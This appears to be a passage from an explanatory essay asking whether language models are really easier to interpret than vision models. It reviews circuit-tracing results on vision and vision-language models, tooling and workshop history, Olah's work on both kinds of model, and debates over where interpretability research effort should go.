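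The researchers averaged each feature over the whole picture to avoid a graph with tens of thousands of links between patches. This also made the calculation about 200 times faster, cutting it to a few seconds per picture. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit had features for green in the first six layers, then for round shapes, then for round fruit, and finally a feature for Granny Smiths. Another circuit built lines from colour contrasts and curves from lines, much as InceptionV1 does.

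The researchers checked the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet pictures using two measures, faithfulness and causality, each averaged over circuits of many sizes. Faithfulness is the share of the class score that remains when only the circuit is left intact. Causality is the average fall in the circuit's later features when its earlier features are removed.

| Measure | Trained on labels | DINOv2 | CLIP |
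|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, feature circuits | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Faithfulness, neuron circuits | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Faithfulness, random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Causality, feature circuits | 54.5% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Causality, random features | 35.6% | 33.9% | 31.1% |

The list evidently included the right features, but the links between them are less certain because random features did more than half as well on causality. The averages also don't show how faithful the Granny Smith circuit is, because that circuit shows only three features per layer. DINOv2 is again the most useful case for the language claim, and its circuits did at least as well as CLIP's on both measures.

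The circuit for a picture of a freight car included a feature for graffiti, which often appears on freight cars in ImageNet. The researchers found similar features in seven classes with known misleading cues and removed them. The model then got better at telling the real objects from pictures that contained only the cue. Its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, with almost no loss of overall accuracy.

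The method skips over the attention blocks and MLPs, whose effects appear only through the gradients in the formula. It can show that green and roundness contribute to the Granny Smith feature, but not which block combined them or how. Averaging over the picture also removes information about whether the green and the round shape were in the same place. Researchers still understand InceptionV1's curve circuit in much more detail, because they could explain its weights well enough to write new ones.

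### Circuits in vision-language models

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, took the method Anthropic had used on Claude and applied it to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They trained a transcoder for the MLP in each of the 34 layers of Gemma's language model, using both text and images. They also changed the method's graphs to allow for two-way attention between visual tokens.

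For a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet", the graph led from general planet features to a feature that responded to both the look of Mars and its name. Features like this, which combine a picture with a concept, appeared only from around layer 20. To test the circuit, the researchers suppressed the visual Mars features in the middle layers and activated Earth features from a separate graph. The later features and the answer changed to Earth, much as replacing Texas with California had changed Claude's answer to "Sacramento".

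The planet features also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, though the picture contained neither. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a purely visual association. That is hard to establish because the model was trained on large amounts of text, where planets and spacecraft often appear together.

Most of the evidence is examples like these from one model. People labelled and grouped the features by hand, and judged the effects of the interventions by looking at the outputs. When a picture required a calculation, such as adding 1 and 2, the researchers found it hard to tell whether a feature helped work out the answer or only represented it.

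Labelling features also took much more computing time than it does for text. A paragraph can provide hundreds of useful examples of what activates a feature, because each word appears in a different context. Gemma turns a picture into 256 tokens, but if most of them show sky, they may be no more informative than a single word. Collecting examples for about 1,000 features in one graph took 20 hours on an H100 data-centre GPU. The researchers used attention maps to see which part of the picture a visual token represented, but the maps sometimes highlighted irrelevant areas.

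The graphs begin with the visual tokens and leave out the image encoder that produces them, so they can't fully explain why Gemma answered that a hand with six fingers had five. The graph for that answer showed a visual feature for hands leading directly to "5", and the researchers found no feature for six objects. The encoder may have failed to pass on the sixth finger, or the language model may not have used that information. Researchers would have to trace the encoder as well to find out which.

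## Where the research effort went and how much it explains

Anthropic published its method for tracing circuits in Claude in 2025, and by 2026 Yang and colleagues had adapted it to images. Researchers also developed the logit lens and the searches for connections between attention heads on text before applying them to images. This order could mean that images are harder. According to the effort explanation, it mainly reflects where people have worked, and language models look easier to interpret because more researchers have studied them, with better tools.

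The explanation is convincing only if something other than ease drew people to language models, so it matters why the field turned to text.

### From images to text

In 2021, researchers did not yet know whether they could interpret language models as they had interpreted image models. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Rob Wiblin passed on a question from several listeners, who wanted to know whether the work on images would extend naturally to models such as GPT-3 or whether researchers would have to reinvent it. Olah had led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, then left to help start Anthropic.

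Olah replied that it was hard to know before trying. He saw no fundamental reason why studying circuits shouldn't work on language, but thought skepticism was reasonable until someone had shown that it did. He had switched to language models very recently and had already worked out a couple of simple circuits. "It actually seems quite easy," he said. Neither he nor Wiblin suggested that language might be the easier case because people had already divided it into concepts.

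According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), many researchers switched to language as GPT-3 and similar models raised interest in it. Others came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning altogether, often because they thought language models might pose an existential risk that a deeper understanding could reduce.

Neel Nanda, who worked with Olah on language models at Anthropic, later gave a similar reason. He thought language models were far more likely than image models to be a core part of how people reach transformative AI, and said this was why most of the field had turned to them. He wrote that very few people had ever worked on image circuits, although their results had helped convince him that reverse-engineering a neural network was possible.

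In both accounts, researchers chose language models because they seemed important. If so, they would have moved to text even if it had been harder to study, and we can infer little about how easy it is from the number of people working on it. But ease may have played some part. Olah's first attempts on text went well, and Nanda noted that one demanding test of circuits would be difficult to apply to images because precisely controlled inputs are much harder to create.

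### Counting tools, workshops and methods

Vision models once had better interpretability tools than language models. OpenAI's Microscope website showed a feature visualization for every neuron in a range of vision models, and Olah liked that it let everyone study the same network. By 2025, the better tools were for language models. Researchers could read and change activations with TransformerLens, display attention patterns with CircuitsVis and train sparse autoencoders with SAELens. They could also download Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders already trained on Google's Gemma 2.

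The closest equivalent for vision transformers was Prisma. One of its contributors writes in *Open-Source Multimodal SAEs* (2025) that TransformerLens inspired Joseph when she created it. Prisma offers activation patching, attention head visualizations and sparse autoencoder training. Language model researchers had these tools earlier, but now people starting on vision transformers don't have to write them from scratch either.

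Interpretability workshops appeared in a similar order. BlackboxNLP, a large workshop for researchers who study language models, has run since 2018. CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, hosted a workshop called Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision in 2025. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) lists Joseph and colleagues' study of steering CLIP among the papers presented there.

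The gap also appears in individual methods. Żukowska and colleagues report that researchers had developed and tested the earlier methods for finding circuits of connections only on language models. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) reports that researchers have used sparse autoencoders extensively on language models, but only more recently on CLIP and Whisper, which transcribes speech.

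But the size of the gap depends on what we count. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that most work has focused on three families of models: convolutional image models, text models like BERT, and text models like GPT. Two of the three are text models, but image models are still among the most studied. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) reports promising work on both vision and language but relatively little on robotics.

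The effort explanation is about working hours, and none of this counts them. A tool such as TransformerLens may have taken a few people a few months and saved thousands of others the same work, while a workshop paper may have taken a weekend or a year.

### Work from before the circuits research

A count that starts with Anthropic's first paper on language models in 2021 leaves out years of research. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that specialists in language processing were publishing detailed analyses of neural networks by 2016. They looked for neurons that tracked sentiment or syntax, studied which words a model attended to, and trained small classifiers, called probes, to find out what information the model's activations contained. Some also changed activations to test their conclusions. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so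 newcomers may not know about the earlier work.

In computer vision, by contrast, the dominant approach was saliency, which highlights the pixels that most influenced a model's answer but doesn't explain what the neurons compute. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency. When researchers applied his approach to language models, the language field already had similar goals and methods. Text had therefore received more relevant effort than the recent papers suggest, which strengthens the effort explanation.

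If effort were all that mattered, this older work should have put language researchers well ahead by 2021. But Olah told 80,000 Hours that year that he didn't know of any work on language that had quite reached the mechanistic explanations and bottom-up understanding of features that he trusted most, though he called himself an amateur in the area.

One possible reason is that the two groups had different aims. Much of the language research started with a concept, such as a part of speech, and tested whether the model represented it, whereas the Circuits researchers started with a neuron and tried to find out what it did. Studies that start with a concept may reveal a lot about a model but add little to a count of explained neurons. So the effort explanation has to compare effort on a particular kind of problem, because a total for all interpretability research would be misleading.

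Saphra found that over three times as many papers at ICML 2020, a major machine learning conference, cited the computer vision conference CVPR as cited any of the main language-processing conferences. Most of those papers had nothing to do with interpretability, but the figure suggests that image models were receiving more attention overall when their circuits were the best understood, and that the lead in interpretability later shifted to language models along with the attention.

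Vision also has an older literature. The forum post *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability* leaves open how far research on circuits and sparse autoencoders is rediscovering earlier work on disentanglement, which tries to separate the properties that a model's representations mix together. A count that includes the early language research should include the disentanglement work as well.

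### Whether effort follows ease

The main objection to the effort explanation is that researchers tend to choose projects they expect to work. If language models were easier to interpret, early successes on text would attract more researchers, who would build more tools and have more successes. The counts would look the same as they do now, but language models would have received more effort because they were easier to interpret.

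There is some evidence of this kind of feedback. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that promising results with sparse autoencoders at Anthropic inspired a flurry of follow-up work. But if Anthropic had started with images and succeeded, researchers could have followed that success in the same way.

Dividing results by the number of researchers doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose that text and images are equally hard, and that it takes four times as many people to explain twice as many circuits, because people explain the easiest ones first. If 900 people work on text and 100 on images, they might explain 30 circuits in text and 10 in images. Text would look three times easier by total, but images would look three times easier per person, with one circuit for every 10 people instead of every 30. Shared tools have the opposite effect and raise the rate for text, because each new person who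 works on it can use what the others have built.

Images might really be harder to interpret than text. They are continuous signals with many dimensions, while text consists of separate tokens that people created. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that this difference can make it substantially harder to match the parts of a vision model to human concepts and to check the match.

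Continuity also helps, though, because feature visualization depends on it. The paper adds that sparse autoencoders have had limited use on vision models. We can't tell from this whether images are harder or researchers have just spent less time on them.

The two explanations imply different results when researchers work more on images. If neglect is the main problem, a little work should sometimes produce a large improvement, and it has several times. One researcher got a sparse autoencoder working on CLIP with about a thousandth of the data that small language models usually needed. LatentLens made 68% of visual tokens readable, compared with 24% for the logit lens. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* also finds that methods from language research carry over with moderate adjustments.

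These examples are weaker than they look because the researchers borrowed heavily from work on text. Adapting a finished method in a few months doesn't show that they could have invented it on images just as quickly. The survey also covers only models that combine images with text, so it can't show how well the methods work on a model such as DINOv2, which learned from images alone.

More research also can't remove every difference between vision and language models. DINOv2 has no output vocabulary for a logit lens to use, and no edit to a photograph is as simple as changing one word in a sentence. Researchers can invent substitutes for both, but people studying language models had an output vocabulary and one-word edits from the start.

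### The same researchers on images and text

Olah worked on both vision and language models, so comparing his work on the two is the closest thing to an experiment. Differences in skill and standards should matter less than they do between unrelated teams. By 2021 he had spent about seven years on interpretability, on and off, including some time on approaches he later abandoned, such as studying how networks bend their data geometrically.

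| | Images, by 2021 | Text, by 2022 | Text, by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the parts | about 3,000 of 10,000 neurons understood quite well | about 35% of sampled neurons followed one rule, on a quick look | 30 million features, found automatically |
| Tracing how they work | a curve circuit rewritten by hand | induction heads | graphs for single prompts, satisfying for about a quarter |
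| Model | InceptionV1 | models with up to 64 layers | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

Induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, were the early success on text. After ABABA, they attend to the token that followed an earlier A and predict B. Anthropic's researchers found them soon after moving to language. Olah's "quite easy" circuits may have been early examples, since he described those circuits as related to learning from the prompt.

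Saphra and Wiegreffe note that a stricter definition of mechanistic interpretability would also require explaining how the model detects that the sequence repeats, and how attending to the earlier tokens leads it to predict B. The hand-written curve circuit comes closer to this standard. But it has less than 1% as many parameters as InceptionV1, and Olah said in 2021 that it was probably the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood.

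InceptionV1 has no attention heads, so induction heads have no counterpart there. Neurons allow a closer comparison, and the group had less success interpreting them in language models than in the vision model, even in the early layers, which had been the easiest part of InceptionV1. If language made networks easier to interpret, a team that already knew how to study neurons should have found the second attempt easier.

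This is good evidence against the idea that language had an advantage from the beginning and researchers only had to look for it. But it isn't a clean comparison of text with images. InceptionV1 was a small convolutional network, while the language models were transformers, some of them much larger. InceptionV1 also later received the highest readability score of 835 image models. A team that had moved from InceptionV1 to a large vision transformer might have had similar trouble.

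The team also changed. Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, who led the detailed studies of curves and CLIP, did not co-write the 2022 paper on neurons in language models. Nanda, who did, came to interpretability through language models. Olah worked in both groups, so they probably looked for similar things, but individual patience and taste may have mattered, especially when studying one family of neurons took months.

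Sparse autoencoders changed the situation in 2023. Within two years, Anthropic had gone from using them on a one-layer model to using them on a commercial version of Claude. The claim that language models are uniquely interpretable doesn't explain this timing well, because text was just as full of human concepts in 2022. The new method made the difference, and researchers soon found that it worked on image models too. Anthropic could also use far more computing power than the people who tried the method on images.

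So the early results favour images, when the researchers relied mainly on individual neurons, and text comes out ahead only in the later work, when they had a better method and more resources. A fairer test would have the same people apply all the methods and resources they now use on Claude to an image model. Gorton's work on InceptionV1 is a small step toward that, but it covered only five layers and didn't attempt anything like the graphs for Claude.

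### Whether other kinds of data deserve more work

People who agree about this history can still disagree about what to do next. In a March 2024 post about Prisma, published in collaboration with Nanda, Joseph argued that work beyond language had become crucial for safety because new models such as Gemini and Claude 3 also handled images, while research on anything except text lagged behind.

One commenter thought "crucial" was too strong. He compared it to saying that researchers must study how to build fusion power plants outside the United States. Fusion plants will eventually have to work in many countries, but nobody has a working one yet, so location isn't the main obstacle. He thought the urgent task was to show that mechanistic interpretability could do something useful in at least one domain, though he considered work on other kinds of data a reasonable way for the field to diversify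 its research.

This argument is about research priorities and doesn't support the idea that images are intractable. The commenter saw no reason to expect the key methods to solve the problem for language but fail for vision. If he was right, there is less reason to think language is special, even though studying images is less urgent for now.

The commenter who had made up the word "frobnoloids" wanted more work on image models for the sake of language models. He thought that because image models are smaller, researchers might come close to understanding a whole one and learn lessons that apply to text. Joseph replied that she mostly agreed with the first commenter about the value of diverse research, and that his criticism might change how she presented the project.

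Nanda thought that, other things being equal, additional effort should go to language models, but he wanted the field to keep studying a variety of models. He was most interested in image research that could answer general questions, such as whether different networks learn the same circuits and how much work would be wasted if developers abandoned the transformer. Sharkey and colleagues, who include Nanda and three researchers from Anthropic, likewise suggest that the field may need to study a wider range of models and data. Findings from only three families of models might not hold for others.

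The imbalance had not disappeared by October 2026. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes the mechanistic interpretability of vision transformers as "still emerging", although it cites six studies from 2025 and 2026 that break down a model's computation into features or circuits. Nanda's reason for favouring text has become less clear-cut. He expected transformative AI to have important multimodal parts, and a model that answers questions about pictures can make a mistake in its image encoder, before its language model processes anything.
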